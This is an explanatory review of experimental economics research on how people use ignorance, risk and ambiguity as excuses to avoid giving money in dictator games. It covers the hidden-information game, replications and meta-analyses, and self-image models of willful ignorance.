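# How people use ambiguity, risk and excuses to avoid acting generously

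## What counts as an excuse, and how experiments detect one

Many people share money with a stranger when the consequences of their choice are plain, but keep it when something makes keeping it look less selfish. An excuse here is a feature of the situation that lets a person act selfishly with less damage to her self-image or reputation. Economists and psychologists study excuses mostly with small sums of real money. Much of their work builds on *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007), which gave the name "moral wiggle room" to situations that obscure the link between a person's choice and its effect on others.

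Suppose a fundraiser at a mall entrance asks a shopper directly for money, and she gives a few dollars. A week later she sees the same fundraiser from the parking lot, walks to another door and gives nothing. The charity needs the money just as much, but now she can say that nobody asked her. *Reluctant altruism*, a 2025 review by Vu and Molho, cites a field experiment in which shoppers avoided the entrance where they could see fundraisers. The review describes such people using an older distinction between "giving", which comes from wanting someone else to be better off, and "giving in", which comes from wanting to look good to others or to oneself.

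When a shopper leaves a mall by a door with no charity collector, it is hard to tell whether they are avoiding the request or taking a shorter walk to their car. Most of the evidence therefore comes from laboratory games, where the experimenter controls the consequences of each choice.

### The dictator game

In the dictator game, the experimenter gives one player, the dictator, a sum of money. The dictator decides how much of it to pass to a second player, the recipient, who has no say. (In the older ultimatum game, the recipient can refuse the offer and leave both players with nothing, so a generous offer may just be a precaution against refusal.) A dictator who cared only about her own income would pass on nothing. In experiments, dictators pass on 28.35% of the money on average, according to a meta-analysis cited in *Understanding moral wiggle room* (tho Pesch, 2023).

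Economists explained giving in the dictator game by assuming that people can care about others' payoffs as well as their own. If x is the dictator's payoff and y is the recipient's, a purely selfish player maximizes x, while a player with social preferences maximizes some function U(x, y) in which the recipient's payoff also counts. She may, for instance, dislike a large gap between x and y and pay to narrow it. On this account, giving reveals a preference for fair outcomes, much as buying a good reveals a preference for that good.

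Dana and colleagues used a dictator game with only two options. Option A gives the dictator $6 and the recipient $1, and option B gives each of them $5 (Spiekermann 2013, *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room*). Choosing B therefore costs the dictator $1 and gives the recipient $4 more. In the plain version, 74% of dictators chose B, although they played once and never learned who the other player was. If only payoffs matter, these dictators get more utility from (5, 5) than from (6, 1), and that should hold however the experimenter presents the choice.

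### Same outcomes, with an excuse added

The experiments test that last implication. One group of dictators makes the plain choice. Another group can reach the same outcomes, but the experimenter adds a possible excuse: a screen that hides the recipient's payoff until the dictator clicks, a timer that may cut her off before she chooses, or a second dictator whose generous choice would be enough to secure the generous outcome. Someone who prefers $5 each to $6 for herself and $1 for the recipient has no reason to choose differently when an excuse is available. If selfish choices become more common anyway, something besides the payoffs must have discouraged them in the plain version. Dana and colleagues found significantly less generosity with these features, and concluded that many people are fair in the plain game mainly because they dislike appearing unfair.

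*What's moral wiggle room?* (Fahrenwaldt, tho Pesch and colleagues, 2024) spells out conditions that this inference depends on and that the original experiments had left implicit. The dictator's interests must conflict with the recipient's, or a selfish choice looks the same as a kind one. The added feature must leave every earlier outcome available, or people may act selfishly because they have no alternative. The two players must not meet again, because fear of retaliation would then also affect the dictator's choice.

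A comparison of groups also cannot identify which individuals used the excuse. Fahrenwaldt and colleagues note that in the 2007 experiments about a quarter of participants were selfish even without wiggle room, and about a third avoided the selfish option even with it. If an excuse never makes anyone more generous, the choices of the remaining people, roughly two in five, depended on it. The preprint *Wigglers and the Willing* tries to measure the effect person by person. Each participant divides money between herself and another person, then between two other people, and then between herself and another person under plausible deniability. The researchers compare the point at which she switches options in each task. But someone who faces both the plain choice and the deniable one in the same session may try to be consistent.

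### When only the chooser's own money makes the difference

If people give less to a charity when the gift might achieve nothing, they may be using the risk as an excuse, or they may simply dislike risk. Comparing a safe gift with a risky one cannot distinguish these explanations. Exley (2016), in *Excusing Selfishness in Charitable Giving*, grants that standard economic models could fully account for such behavior, so she adds a second comparison. Her participants evaluated risky payoffs for themselves and for a charity, sometimes with a tradeoff between their own money and the charity's and sometimes without one.

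In an invented example, a woman values a coin flip for $10 to the charity the same as a certain $4 to the charity, and a coin flip for $10 for herself the same as a certain $4 for herself. She also values a certain $10 for the charity the same as $6 for herself. If she values smaller donations at the same rate, she should want at least $2.40 for herself before giving up the charity's coin flip. If she gives it up for $1, dislike of risk cannot explain the $1.40 difference, because the $4 value already reflects how she treats risk when her own money is not competing with the charity's.

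Exley's participants responded very similarly to both kinds of risk when no tradeoff was involved. They treated the two kinds differently when their own money was at stake, and she concludes that they used risk as an excuse not to give. This comparison is much better evidence of an excuse than a fall in giving alone, and it can also provide evidence against one. Vu and Molho report an experiment by Exley and Kessler in which participants avoided information about other people's payoffs even when the decision could not affect their own earnings. Those participants had no selfish choice to excuse and were probably not paying much attention. A study that counted every uninformed choice as self-serving would therefore overstate how much people want excuses.

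A preference, such as a settled dislike of risk, should show up whether or not the chooser's own money is at stake, and so should an ordinary mistake, such as misreading a table. An excuse should appear mainly when it benefits the chooser. A changed social norm is much harder to distinguish from an excuse. Spiekermann, drawing on work with Weiss, suggests that some dictators take the norm of fairness to require sacrifice only when the effect on the recipient is certain. If they sincerely hold that view, they are not pretending to care about fairness. Outsiders partly agree with them, according to studies cited by Fahrenwaldt and colleagues, in which observers rated a selfish choice as less inappropriate when the dictator had avoided the facts than when she had known them.

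Experimenters can test whether someone sincerely holds a rule or uses it as an excuse by having her divide money between two strangers. If she sincerely holds the rule, she should follow it there too. If she applies it only when her own share is at stake, it begins to look like an excuse. But a norm can be both sincere and convenient, and no single comparison can show whether the belief or the convenience came first. Moradi and Nesterov (2017) go further and dispute that the 2007 results show image concern to be the main motive.

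### Who the excuse is for

A person's social image is what other people conclude about her character, and her self-image is what she concludes about it herself. Most excuses could protect either one. Someone who did not notice a collection box can give that as her reason for not donating, both to her neighbors and to herself. A few experiments distinguish protecting social image from protecting self-image.

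Ockenfels and Werner, whose study Spiekermann describes, ran a dictator game with 701 members of the public through the website of the German newspaper *Die Welt*. The dictator had either €1,000 or €3,000 to divide. Some recipients learned only what they received, and others also learned how much the dictator had started with. Among dictators with €3,000, 7.6% gave exactly €500 when the recipient could not know the original sum, against 2.6% when the recipient would find out. There is little reason to give that amount out of €3,000 except to pass for someone splitting €1,000 equally. The dictator knew the true sum in both cases, so the difference must come from what the recipient would think. The difference is small, though, and most dictators did not hide in this way.

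Vu and Molho describe an experiment in which dictators with $10 to divide could instead take $9 and leave, and the recipient would never learn that there had been a game. Forty percent took the $9. This makes little sense on payoffs alone, because a selfish dictator could have stayed and kept $10, and a slightly generous one could have kept $9 and given away the remaining dollar. When recipients would not learn of the game even if the dictator stayed, almost nobody took the $9.

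Other evidence points inward. Vu and Molho cite a study in which people recycled fewer bottles once the machine offered to donate their deposit to charity, and a machine is in no position to think badly of anyone. Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, a comment on the 2007 paper, repeated the test of whether people choose to stay ignorant of the consequences for others. They used a double-blind procedure, meant to keep even the experimenter from connecting a choice with a person, and they confirmed the original finding. And when Molho and colleagues, in a study across 20 countries, published participants' donation decisions online, giving hardly changed. (The decisions appeared under pseudonyms, which is a mild form of exposure.)

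However, tho Pesch reports that Grossman's 2015 experiment found signs of social image concern and none of self-image concern. Grossman varied what other people would learn about a choice and, separately, how likely the choice was to take effect. Both social image and self-image probably matter, in proportions that depend on who is watching. Vu and Molho put more weight on guilt and self-image. This disagreement matters for the attempt to turn moral wiggle room into a theory.

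### Four groups of excuses

The excuses that researchers have tested fall into four groups, according to what the situation leaves open.

- Not knowing. Information about the effect on others is easy to get, and the person leaves it alone. When she does so on purpose, researchers call it willful ignorance.
- Uncertain outcomes. She knows what the gift is meant to do, but it may fail. The uncertainty counts as risk when the probabilities are known and as ambiguity when they are not.
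- Unclear causation. The bad outcome could have come from chance, a machine or another person, so nobody can be sure that she brought it about.
- Convenient interpretation. The facts are available, but they allow more than one reading, or more than one rule of fairness applies, and she settles on the cheaper one.

A single person can use several of these at once. Spiekermann gives the example of a frequent flyer who accepts that people should not cause needless emissions. He avoids looking at the emissions figures for his own flights, which is a case of not knowing. He also enjoys hearing that planes are becoming more efficient and tells himself that nobody else follows the strict rule anyway, which are both cases of convenient interpretation.

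Spiekermann classifies excuses differently, by whether a person distorts beliefs about the facts of the action or about the norms that apply to it, and whether those beliefs are her own or someone else's. The dictator who passes off €3,000 as €1,000 distorts someone else's beliefs about the facts. The frequent flyer distorts his own beliefs about both facts and norms. Spiekermann's scheme helps identify who is being deceived, but sorting excuses by what the situation leaves open corresponds more closely to what an experimenter can add or remove.

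### Moral wiggle room as a testable theory

Fahrenwaldt and colleagues argue that the 2007 paper never stated its theory precisely enough to test. Their main complaint is that it conflated accountability, intentions and norms. It defined wiggle room as a missing link between what the dictator does and what happens to the recipient, which concerns accountability, or whether the dictator caused the outcome. But it explained the fall in generosity partly by saying that the fairness norm had weakened. Less accountability does not imply a weaker norm, because a person whom nobody can hold to account may act selfishly even if the norm is as strict as before.

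Their revised definition of wiggle room is any feature of a situation that makes it harder for others to tell from a self-serving outcome whether the person intended to be selfish. Wiggle room can therefore exist even when everyone can see what the person did. In one experiment they cite, third parties could see the dictator's choice but punished a self-serving one less if the dictator had not looked up the recipient's payoff. They no longer count the treatment with two dictators as wiggle room, because a recipient who gets the selfish outcome can infer that both dictators chose it, and they attribute its effect to diffusion of responsibility instead.

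The theory proposes that wiggle room leads to selfish behavior by three routes: people expect less damage to their social image, see the selfish choice as less inappropriate, and anticipate less guilt. Expected image damage is the main route. Seeing the selfish choice as less inappropriate lowers the damage people expect, which in turn reduces the guilt they anticipate. The theory also predicts the largest effect among people who care a good deal about their image and are only moderately generous, since the very generous will give and the very selfish will keep the money with or without wiggle room.

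They also say that a rise in selfish behavior under wiggle room, with no evidence for any of the three routes, would prove them wrong. This clearly improves on the original, which allowed for other mechanisms without naming them. The standard is still lenient, because support for any one route is enough to sustain the theory, and the three are likely to be correlated.

The priority given to social image is the weaker point. Fahrenwaldt and colleagues base it partly on Grossman's experiment, but the double-blind replication fits it poorly, as does the behavior of people who stay ignorant even when nobody will find out. They list this question among those that could force a revision. One possible explanation they mention is that people may feel watched even when they are alone, and follow the norms they would follow in front of an audience.

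## Choosing not to know in the hidden-information game

Hiding the recipient's payoffs has led to far more follow-up research than either of the other two features that Dana, Weber and Kuang added in 2007, according to a review by Grossman and Hua (2025), *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*. Researchers call this version the hidden-information game.

The dictator's own payoffs are the same as in the plain game, but the recipient's depend on which of two equally likely states applies.

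| | Conflict state | Alignment state |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | Dictator $6, recipient $1 | Dictator $6, recipient $5 |
| Option B | Dictator $5, recipient $5 | Dictator $5, recipient $1 |

The conflict state is the same as the plain game. In the alignment state, A is better for both players, so nobody has a good reason to pick B. The dictator knows that both states are possible, but not which one applies. She can click a button to find out for free, or choose without looking.

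If she does not look, the two options look equally good for the recipient, since each pays the recipient either $1 or $5, an average of $3. She can take the extra dollar and truthfully say that she had no reason to think B would have been kinder. If she clicks and then acts generously, she takes B in the conflict state and A in the alignment state. She earns $5.50 on average and the recipient always gets $5. Compared with taking A without looking, this costs her an average of 50 cents and gains the recipient an average of $2. The selfish step is therefore not clicking, because A is a reasonable choice when she doesn't know the state.

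A dictator who prefers the equal split should click, because she needs the information to get it. One who cares only about her own money has no reason to click. In the plain game, 74% of dictators chose B. If only payoffs mattered, about the same share should click here, and about the same share of those in the conflict state should choose B.

In Dana and colleagues' experiment, 44% of dictators never clicked to reveal the other player's payoffs, and only 37% of all dictators in the conflict state chose B. Spiekermann reports that 86% of the dictators who stayed ignorant took A, compared with only 25% of those who clicked and learned they were in the conflict state.

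These percentages come from very few people. The smallest group that fits all the published figures is 32 dictators, 16 in each state, who would have chosen as follows.

| | Clicked, chose A | Clicked, chose B | Did not click, chose A | Did not click, chose B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict state | 2 | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| Alignment state | 9 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

The smallest plain-game group that could produce the 74% figure is 19 dictators, 14 of whom chose B. If the group was that size, the share choosing B fell from 14 of 19 to 6 of 16, or 37%. If three of the eight dictators who stayed ignorant in the conflict state had clicked and chosen B, the second share would have been 56%. In the alignment state, one dictator clicked, learned that A was better for both players, and chose B anyway. Two others gave up a dollar by choosing B without clicking, although B was no better for the recipient on average.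 These choices were probably mistakes, and some of the dictators who did not click may also have made mistakes.

### Repeating the experiment

Because the original study was so small, replications matter. Larson and Capra, whose double-blind version was described earlier, also worried that the button itself might have affected dictators' choices. Clicking it takes a little effort and delays the dictator's payment. People also tend to judge a harmful omission less harshly than an equally harmful act, so doing nothing may have felt more innocent than clicking and then choosing A. Larson and Capra therefore gave each dictator two folders, one marked to reveal the recipient's payoffs and the other marked not to reveal them. She had to open one, and either took the same time and effort.

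Even so, 53% of the dictators opened the folder that kept them ignorant. In the conflict state, 22% made the generous choice, compared with 78% in the plain game. So laziness about the button cannot be the whole explanation. But Larson and Capra recruited only 54 students, half of whom were recipients, and their percentages fit groups of nine dictators. Their reported p-value of 0.028 matches a one-sided test comparing seven generous choices in nine with two in nine. A two-sided test on the same numbers gives about 0.057, above the usual 0.05 threshold.

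Of the dictators who looked and found a conflict, 60% kept the money anyway, compared with 25% in the original 2007 study. Larson and Capra suggest that these dictators felt less guilty because the recipient could not be sure they had looked. But the 60% is probably three people out of five, so the difference may be due to chance.

Larger samples have since confirmed that many people do not look. Grossman and Hua collected data from 14 published studies of the game, in which 1,492 of 3,332 participants (45%) chose without revealing the hidden payoffs. The median ignorance rate across the studies was 44%, the same as in the original. The participants included students in laboratories and workers on online platforms, and in some versions the recipient was a charity.

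The rate varied widely, however, from 16% to 73%, though it was above a third in 11 of the 14 studies. With samples of a few dozen, chance would produce some of that spread, but Grossman and Hua also describe large differences between versions of the game within the same study. The 44% figure is therefore a fair description of the typical experiment but a poor guide to what people will do in a new setting.

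### What the pooled results show

Some people who choose ignorance would have kept the money anyway, so the ignorance rate does not measure how much generosity is lost. Vu, Soraperra, Leib and colleagues (2023) estimated the loss in *Ignorance by Choice*, the first meta-analysis of willful ignorance. They pooled 56 treatment effects from 22 studies, covering 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants. Forty percent of participants avoided the information. Generous choices fell from 55% when the experimenter told people the consequences to 39% when people could choose not to know, a drop of 15.6 percentage points.

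The fall is smaller than the 37 points in the original experiment, as is common when a small first study has a striking result. It is still large, given that the payoffs are the same and people can reveal the facts with one click.

Vu and colleagues then tested whether the ignorance was deliberate by comparing people who had asked for the information with people who had received it automatically. Those who asked were about 7 percentage points more generous, Vu explains in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. Generous people were therefore more likely to look. If the people who didn't click had been a random selection of distracted or confused participants, the two groups would have been about equally generous.

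A rough calculation shows how far this evidence goes. Take 100 participants who match the pooled figures. Fifty-five of them would share if they knew the consequences, and 45 would not. Sixty people click, and about 62% of those share, which makes 37. So about 18 of the 55 potential sharers never looked, and neither did about 22 of the 45 who would have kept the money in any case. (The percentages come from separate analyses, so the counts are approximate.)

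The 22 would not have been generous even if they had known, so their ignorance did not reduce generosity. Nearly all of the fall comes from the 18, who may have been looking for an excuse. Vu and Leib acknowledge in Scientific American's *Why Some People Choose Not to Know* that some participants may have missed the button by accident. But they argue that confusion, laziness or indifference cannot be the only cause, because people who clicked were more generous than people who were simply told.

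That works for confusion, and for laziness if generous and selfish people are equally lazy, but not for indifference. People who do not care what happens to the recipient have no reason to click, and their absence alone would make the remaining group look more generous. If some potential sharers were also careless, both pooled results would follow even if nobody wanted an excuse. The comparison is good evidence that clicking depends on how much people care about the recipient, but much weaker evidence that the 18 were protecting their self-image. Other experiments bear more directly on that dispute over motives.

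Publication bias is another concern, since journals may prefer experiments in which the excuse worked. *Willful Ignorance*, an early conference abstract from the same project, reported that publication status did not explain the differences between studies (p = 0.26). The country and whether participants were students did not explain them either. The publication result is limited evidence against publication bias, because a test with a few dozen effects at most can easily miss a real difference, and it excludes experiments that the researchers never found. The abstract also reported a somewhat larger effect than the final paper. In the abstract, the odds of a generous choice under hidden information were 41% of the odds under full information, while the published rates of 55% and 39% imply a ratio of about 52%.

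### When people look and when they do not

Some of the variation between experiments follows the incentives. Grossman and Hua report that people avoid information less when getting it or being fair costs them less. They also cite experiments in which some people stayed ignorant even though it cost them money. A purely selfish person would instead take the money and ignore what she learned. Time pressure makes ignorance more common.

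People also look less when the selfish option is unlikely to hurt anyone, as Feiler found in a 2014 experiment that Grossman and Hua describe. They explain that ignorance is less morally serious when harm is unlikely. But the information is also less useful then. If the selfish option hurts someone only one time in ten, looking will change a generous person's choice only one time in ten, and may not be worth even a small effort. The finding is about equally consistent with people seeking an excuse and with people sensibly saving effort.

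The influence of other people is harder to predict. In several experiments, beliefs about what others do or approve of affected how many people stayed ignorant. Hua found that just asking participants about those beliefs greatly reduced ignorance, but it is unclear why. The presence of a third party who might reveal the facts only sometimes changes behavior. Robbett, Walsh and Matthews found that ignorance let people, particularly Republicans, be more selfish toward members of their own political party. One possible explanation is that people feel more obliged to their own side, and ignorance lets them escape that obligation.

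Moral language has had mixed effects on avoidance. Drawing attention to responsibility or consequences has reduced it in some experiments, but describing the selfish act as corruption made no difference, and neither did cues meant to arouse empathy. The default and the screen layout, however, can change the ignorance rate a great deal. In pilot studies that Grossman and Hua cite, minor changes in the wording of the question could do so too. A low ignorance rate may therefore reflect the experiment's instructions more than its participants.

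Several experiments found no effect. Two were about charitable giving, including a 2019 study of strategic ignorance by Lind, Nyborg and Pauls with Norwegian participants. In two others, trust between the players mattered. One of these, by van der Weele and colleagues, tested whether an excuse would weaken reciprocity, and people who had something to repay largely resisted the excuse. Perhaps people find it harder to ignore a debt to a particular person than a general duty to be fair to a stranger.

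The Norwegian result is harder to explain. Norwegians may be unusually willing to find out how their choices affect others, or giving to a charity may differ from dividing money with another participant. The charity alone cannot account for the result, since other researchers have found willful ignorance with charities as recipients. A single failed replication in Norway also cannot show that the country was the reason.

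### The same game in 20 countries

Molho, Soraperra and colleagues, in *Guilt drives prosociality across 20 countries*, ran the same experiment in every country, as a proper comparison requires. They tested 7,978 people, about 400 in most countries. The earlier meta-analysis had drawn on Western samples, while this study included Kenya, Indonesia, Egypt, Brazil, Japan and the United States. Norway was not among the 20, so the study cannot settle the question that Lind and colleagues raised.

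Each participant made choices with the recipient's payoffs hidden, with full information in private, and with full information in public. In every country, participants chose generously less often when the payoffs were hidden. According to the University of Amsterdam's *Guilt makes us more prosocial* (2025), 60% chose generously when they knew the consequences and 41% when they could avoid knowing. Vu and Molho put the average gap at 20 points, somewhat larger than the gap in the meta-analysis.

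The researchers committed to their analysis before collecting the data, and reviewers assessed the plan in advance, so the result does not depend on picking a favorable comparison afterwards. The same people faced both the hidden and the full-information settings, and the gap was still about 20 points, even though any wish to look consistent would have narrowed it.

The size of the gap varied from country to country, and Molho and colleagues could not explain why. They had expected societies to differ in whether they rely more on guilt, which people feel when they break their own standards, or on shame, which they feel when others think less of them. They therefore used a questionnaire to ask participants how they would feel after offenses such as lying, damaging property or committing fraud. People who leaned toward guilt were more generous in every setting, and their generosity also fell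 more when they could avoid the facts, but countries whose people leaned toward guilt did not show the same pattern.

The result for individuals suggests that people who would feel worst about a selfish choice gain the most from not knowing whether their choice is selfish. But the experiment varied what people knew and only measured how prone they were to guilt, so guilt-prone people may differ from others in ways that the questionnaire did not capture. The paper's title is stronger than this part of the evidence justifies.

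Publishing decisions online had a negligible effect even among people prone to shame. Molho acknowledges in a research briefing, *Wilfully ignoring inconvenient information decreases prosociality across diverse cultures* (2025), that observers who could track someone's reputation and act on it later might have a much stronger effect. Vu and Molho also cite a 42-nation experiment by Romano and colleagues, in which people cooperated more when other participants could see their decisions. The 20-country result is therefore evidence that being seen by anonymous strangers online has little influence, but it is much weaker evidence about being seen by neighbors or colleagues.

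### Avoiding information in order to stay generous

A few people avoid information for the opposite reason, to keep themselves from acting selfishly. Suppose a woman has promised to give up an overtime shift so that a colleague can have it, and someone offers to tell her how much the shift pays. She would rather not hear the figure, because a large one might change her mind. Grossman and Hua cite experiments by Moradi and by Kandul and Ritov in which some participants avoided payoff information to commit themselves to the generous choice.

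Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak call the older idea behind this "cooperating without looking". A friend who agrees to help before asking how long it will take shows that she would help even if it took all day, so people have good reason to trust her more than a friend who asks first.

Such people probably explain very little of the ignorance in the standard game. The dictator already knows that A pays her a dollar more, so staying ignorant does not hide the temptation from her. It also prevents her from helping reliably, because if she doesn't look, the recipient gets $3 on average whether she chooses A or B. In the 2007 experiment, 86% of the people who stayed ignorant took the extra dollar. Grossman and Hua call prosocial ignorance rare and note that it often disappears after a small change in framing or incentives.

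## Why people stay ignorant, and models of self-image

### A benchmark without image concerns

Suppose a dictator cares only about how much money she and the recipient get, and values each dollar the recipient gets as much as θ (theta) dollars of her own. Her utility is x + θy, where x is her payoff and y is the recipient's. In the conflict state, option A is worth 6 + θ to her and option B is worth 5 + 5θ, so she chooses B if θ is above 1/4.

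If she does not know the state, the recipient gets $3 on average from either option, so she takes A and expects 6 + 3θ. If she clicks and θ is above 1/4, she chooses B in the conflict state and A in the alignment state, and expects 5.5 + 5θ. Clicking gains her 2θ − 0.5, which is positive only if θ is above 1/4. So the people who should click are the same people who would choose B in the plain game. Everyone else takes A in both states and has no use for the information.

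Hiding the payoffs should therefore change nothing, but in the 2007 experiment more dictators stayed ignorant than chose selfishly when the payoffs were visible. Either people care about something besides the payoffs, or many did not think the choice through.

The benchmark also fails in the exit experiment by Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006), which Vu and Molho describe. Many dictators gave up a $10 game for $9, but only when the recipient would have learned of the game if they stayed. This contrast makes confusion an unlikely explanation. Self-image is not a good explanation either, because a dictator who did not want to see herself keep the money had the same reason to leave whether or not the recipient would find out. These dictators were probably paying a dollar to avoid the recipient's bad opinion or disappointment. The hidden-information game, however, needs a different explanation, because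 the recipient never learns whether the dictator clicked.

### How deliberate ignorance can protect a self-image

People who stay ignorant on purpose know that they chose to, so it is not obvious why their ignorance should excuse them. Grossman and van der Weele answer this with a mathematical model in *Self-Image and Strategic Ignorance in Moral Dilemmas* (2013), and later published the model in *Self-image and willful ignorance in social decisions* (2017).

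In their self-signaling model, people learn about their own character from their choices, and choose with that in mind. It assumes a person cannot observe her own motives directly. One part of her knows how much she cares about others and makes the decisions. Another part sees only what she did and what she knew at the time, and judges her from that. The second part could also be her future self, who has forgotten why she acted as she did.

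In the model, a generous act costs the person c. With probability p it brings others a benefit w, which is larger than c, and otherwise it brings them nothing. Before deciding, she can find out which is true at a cost k, which is zero in the standard game. Her utility is

u = a(θW − c) − kI + μE[θ | σ, a; s]

Here a is 1 if she acts generously and 0 if not, W is the actual benefit (w or zero), and I is 1 if she looks. The last term is her self-image. E[θ | σ, a; s] is the average θ among people who would make the same choice a with the same information σ, given the strategy s that each type of person follows, and μ (mu) is how much she cares about that average.

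A share ε of the population is purely selfish and doesn't care about image, so θ and μ are both zero for them. The others have a θ between 0 and 1 and care about their image, but their μ is smaller than c, so none of them would be generous for image alone.

In this model, the image value of a choice depends on who else makes it. Grossman and van der Weele therefore look for an equilibrium, in which everyone makes her best choice given what each choice implies about her, and those implications are correct. They prove that if p is high enough and looking costs close to nothing, there is an equilibrium with a threshold θ\*. People above the threshold look and are generous if it would help, while people below it keep their money without looking. When looking is free, some purely selfish people also look out of curiosity, but keep their money whatever they learn.

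In this equilibrium, only purely selfish people learn that generosity would help and still refuse. Anyone else who did so would have to conclude that she was purely selfish too. If she stays ignorant, she is grouped with everyone below the threshold, many of whom care about others to some extent. Ignorance therefore hurts her self-image less than a knowingly selfish choice would.

The threshold is the θ at which looking and not looking are equally good:

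(1 − p)μφ₀ + p(θ\*w − c + μφ₁) − k = μφᵢ

The average θ is φᵢ among people who stay ignorant, φ₁ among those who look and are generous, and φ₀ among those who look and learn that generosity would not help.

In an invented example, a generous act costs $1 and has an 80% chance of bringing someone else $1.50. Looking is free, a perfect image is worth 40 cents (μ = 0.4), θ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the purely selfish are too few to affect the averages. The threshold is then 0.5. People who do not look have an average θ of 0.25, so their self-image is worth 10 cents. People above the threshold average 0.75, so theirs is worth 30 cents. The table compares three people.

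| θ | Does not look | Looks, and generosity would help (80%) | Looks, and it would not help (20%) | Average if she looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 10 cents | 0 cents (keeps the money) | 30 cents | 6 cents |
| 0.48 | 10 cents | 2 cents (is generous) | 30 cents | 7.6 cents |
| 0.60 | 10 cents | 20 cents (is generous) | 30 cents | 22 cents |

The woman with a θ of 0.48 can truthfully tell herself that she would have been generous if she had known it would help. But she prefers not to know, because the information would probably lead her to spend a dollar for a total benefit of $1.02. Vu and Molho describe an experiment in which some participants similarly avoided seeing unfair treatment that they would have had a responsibility to punish, but tended to punish it when they had to see it.

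### What the model needs to explain the loss of generosity

Concern for self-image alone does not make people stay ignorant. Grossman and van der Weele show that their model also has an equilibrium in which people who care about their image never stay ignorant if finding out is easy. In that equilibrium, they would see ignorance as a worse sign about themselves than knowingly acting selfishly. The model allows both outcomes, and Grossman and van der Weele leave it to experiments to show which occurs.

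The condition on p matters too, because if generosity probably would not help, people can look and get a good self-image, probably without having to give anything up. If θ is spread evenly and hardly anyone is purely selfish, ignorance requires p to be above one half, but the 2007 experiment used exactly one half. One half can be enough if many purely selfish people look, because this makes looking a weaker sign of good character.

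Even when people stay ignorant, generosity need not fall. In the example above, 50% stay ignorant, but about 53% would be selfish if everyone knew the consequences, so the chance to avoid the facts makes people slightly more generous. Experiments find the opposite. To get that result, Grossman and van der Weele have to assume that a moderate share of people are purely selfish, that most of these people look when it is free, and that everyone else cares strongly about their image. In the plain game, all the purely selfish people keep the money, so a generous choice clearly distinguishes a person from them. In the hidden-information game, many of them click to see the consequences, so clicking distinguishes a person much less. Some people who would have been generous in the plain game therefore don't click.

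The model's explanation of lost generosity therefore depends on selfish people being curious. Grossman and van der Weele cite studies from quite different settings in which people sought information they had no use for, but one of their own experiments provides more direct evidence.

### Testing the model

At the University of California, Santa Barbara, Grossman and van der Weele had one group of dictators play the standard hidden-information game, and 54% stayed ignorant. Dictators in another group had to say what they would choose in each state, and could reveal the actual state on the same screen. Only 26% of them stayed ignorant.

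In the benchmark, the difference should go the other way, because a dictator who wants a fair outcome needs the information before she chooses and has less use for it once she has specified a choice for each state. Self-signaling can explain the result. A dictator who has already said she would take A in the conflict state cannot protect her self-image by not clicking. The authors acknowledge that the prediction still depends on curiosity, since nothing in the model makes people click once the choice is settled. Curiosity seems to have been common, as 71% of the 17 dictators who had chosen A in both states clicked anyway.

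Those 17 also count against the idea that people avoid the facts only because they would feel guilty about the harm, because by clicking they risked learning that they had cost the recipient $4. But they may have been the people least prone to guilt. Inattention could also explain some of the difference between the groups, since a dictator who has to choose for each state must look at both sets of payoffs.

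A second experiment, in Frankfurt, tested whether anyone would pay to stay ignorant. The selfish option paid the dictator €10 and the other option paid €6. When ignorance cost 50 cents, 12% of dictators paid for it. No one who cared only about payoffs would do that, but in the self-signaling model, people below the threshold prefer ignorance and may pay a little for it.

That 12% is only four people out of 33, and one or two of them may have made a mistake. The true share could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 28%. Cain and Dana independently found that a minority would pay, so error alone is a less likely explanation. The ignorance rate also more than doubled when the information cost 50 cents, but the benchmark predicts that too.

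The model holds only if a selfish choice made in ignorance looks better than the same choice made knowingly. The Frankfurt recipients rated how "social" each choice was, and they rated the selfish choice as more social when it was made in ignorance. The researchers asked recipients because dictators might have given self-serving answers, so the ratings show how dictators look to others and are only indirect evidence of how they see themselves.

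Of the 11 dictators who stayed ignorant when information was free, three said they wanted to avoid a bad conscience and two said they wanted to avoid "having to be nice". But three other dictators looked, learned that their interests conflicted with the recipient's, took the money, and then falsely told the researchers that they had not looked. These three apparently cared about what the researchers would think.

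### Identity, duty and guilt

Self-signaling belongs to a broader approach that the economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole began developing in 2002. In *Identity as Self-Image*, Bénabou and Henkel (2025) contrast this approach with George Akerlof and Rachel Kranton's theory, in which identity comes mainly from group membership and people suffer when they break the group's norms. For Bénabou and Tirole, identity is what a person believes about her own traits, values, goals and social ties. She is uncertain about these and infers them partly from her own actions.

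A good self-image may simply be pleasant, but Bénabou and Henkel also list practical reasons to want one. People who believe they are capable or committed try harder, recover better from setbacks, and convince others more easily. A favorable belief is also worth more to someone who has more invested in it. For example, someone with many friends in a community gains more from believing she is loyal to it.

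This account depends on people being unsure how generous they are. If a woman knew exactly how generous she was, she would learn nothing about herself from one selfish choice and would need no excuse for it. Bénabou and Henkel observe that people with insecure identities, such as recent converts, are often the most zealous in affirming them.

Bénabou and Tirole used a similar model in 2011 to explain why people treat some questions as taboo and refuse to consider them. According to Grossman and van der Weele, that model does not include both the decision to stay ignorant and the moral choice that follows, so researchers cannot use it to compare harming someone knowingly with doing so unknowingly.

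Karine Nyborg's 2011 model of duty-oriented consumers explains ignorance without signaling. Such a consumer feels bad when she contributes less to a public good than she thinks she should. The more good she believes contributing does, the more she feels obliged to contribute. She may therefore prefer not to find out how much good it does, even if she already knows exactly what kind of person she is. In Grossman and van der Weele's model, ignorance instead limits what a person can conclude about herself.

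Guilt could have a similar effect if it grows faster than the chance of having done harm. Suppose a dictator would feel $2 worth of guilt if she knew she had hurt the recipient, but only 50 cents' worth if the chance was one half. If she takes A without looking, she feels 50 cents' worth. If she looks and takes A regardless, she has an even chance of feeling the full $2 worth, which averages $1. Grossman and van der Weele acknowledge that guilt of this kind could explain ignorance, but a guilt model has to assume this pattern, whereas their model derives it from what each choice implies about a person's character.

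### How much of the ignorance is inattention

In all these models, people who stay ignorant have some reason to prefer it. Exley and Kessler (2023), in *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, tested how many people would stay ignorant even without such a reason. They ran the usual game and a version in which the decision-maker's payoff went to a stranger, so that participants chose only how much two other people received. The layout, the hidden information and the moment at which people could reveal it were the same in both versions. In the second, participants could not be selfish, and anyone who wanted to look fair could reveal the information and choose the fair option without giving up any money.

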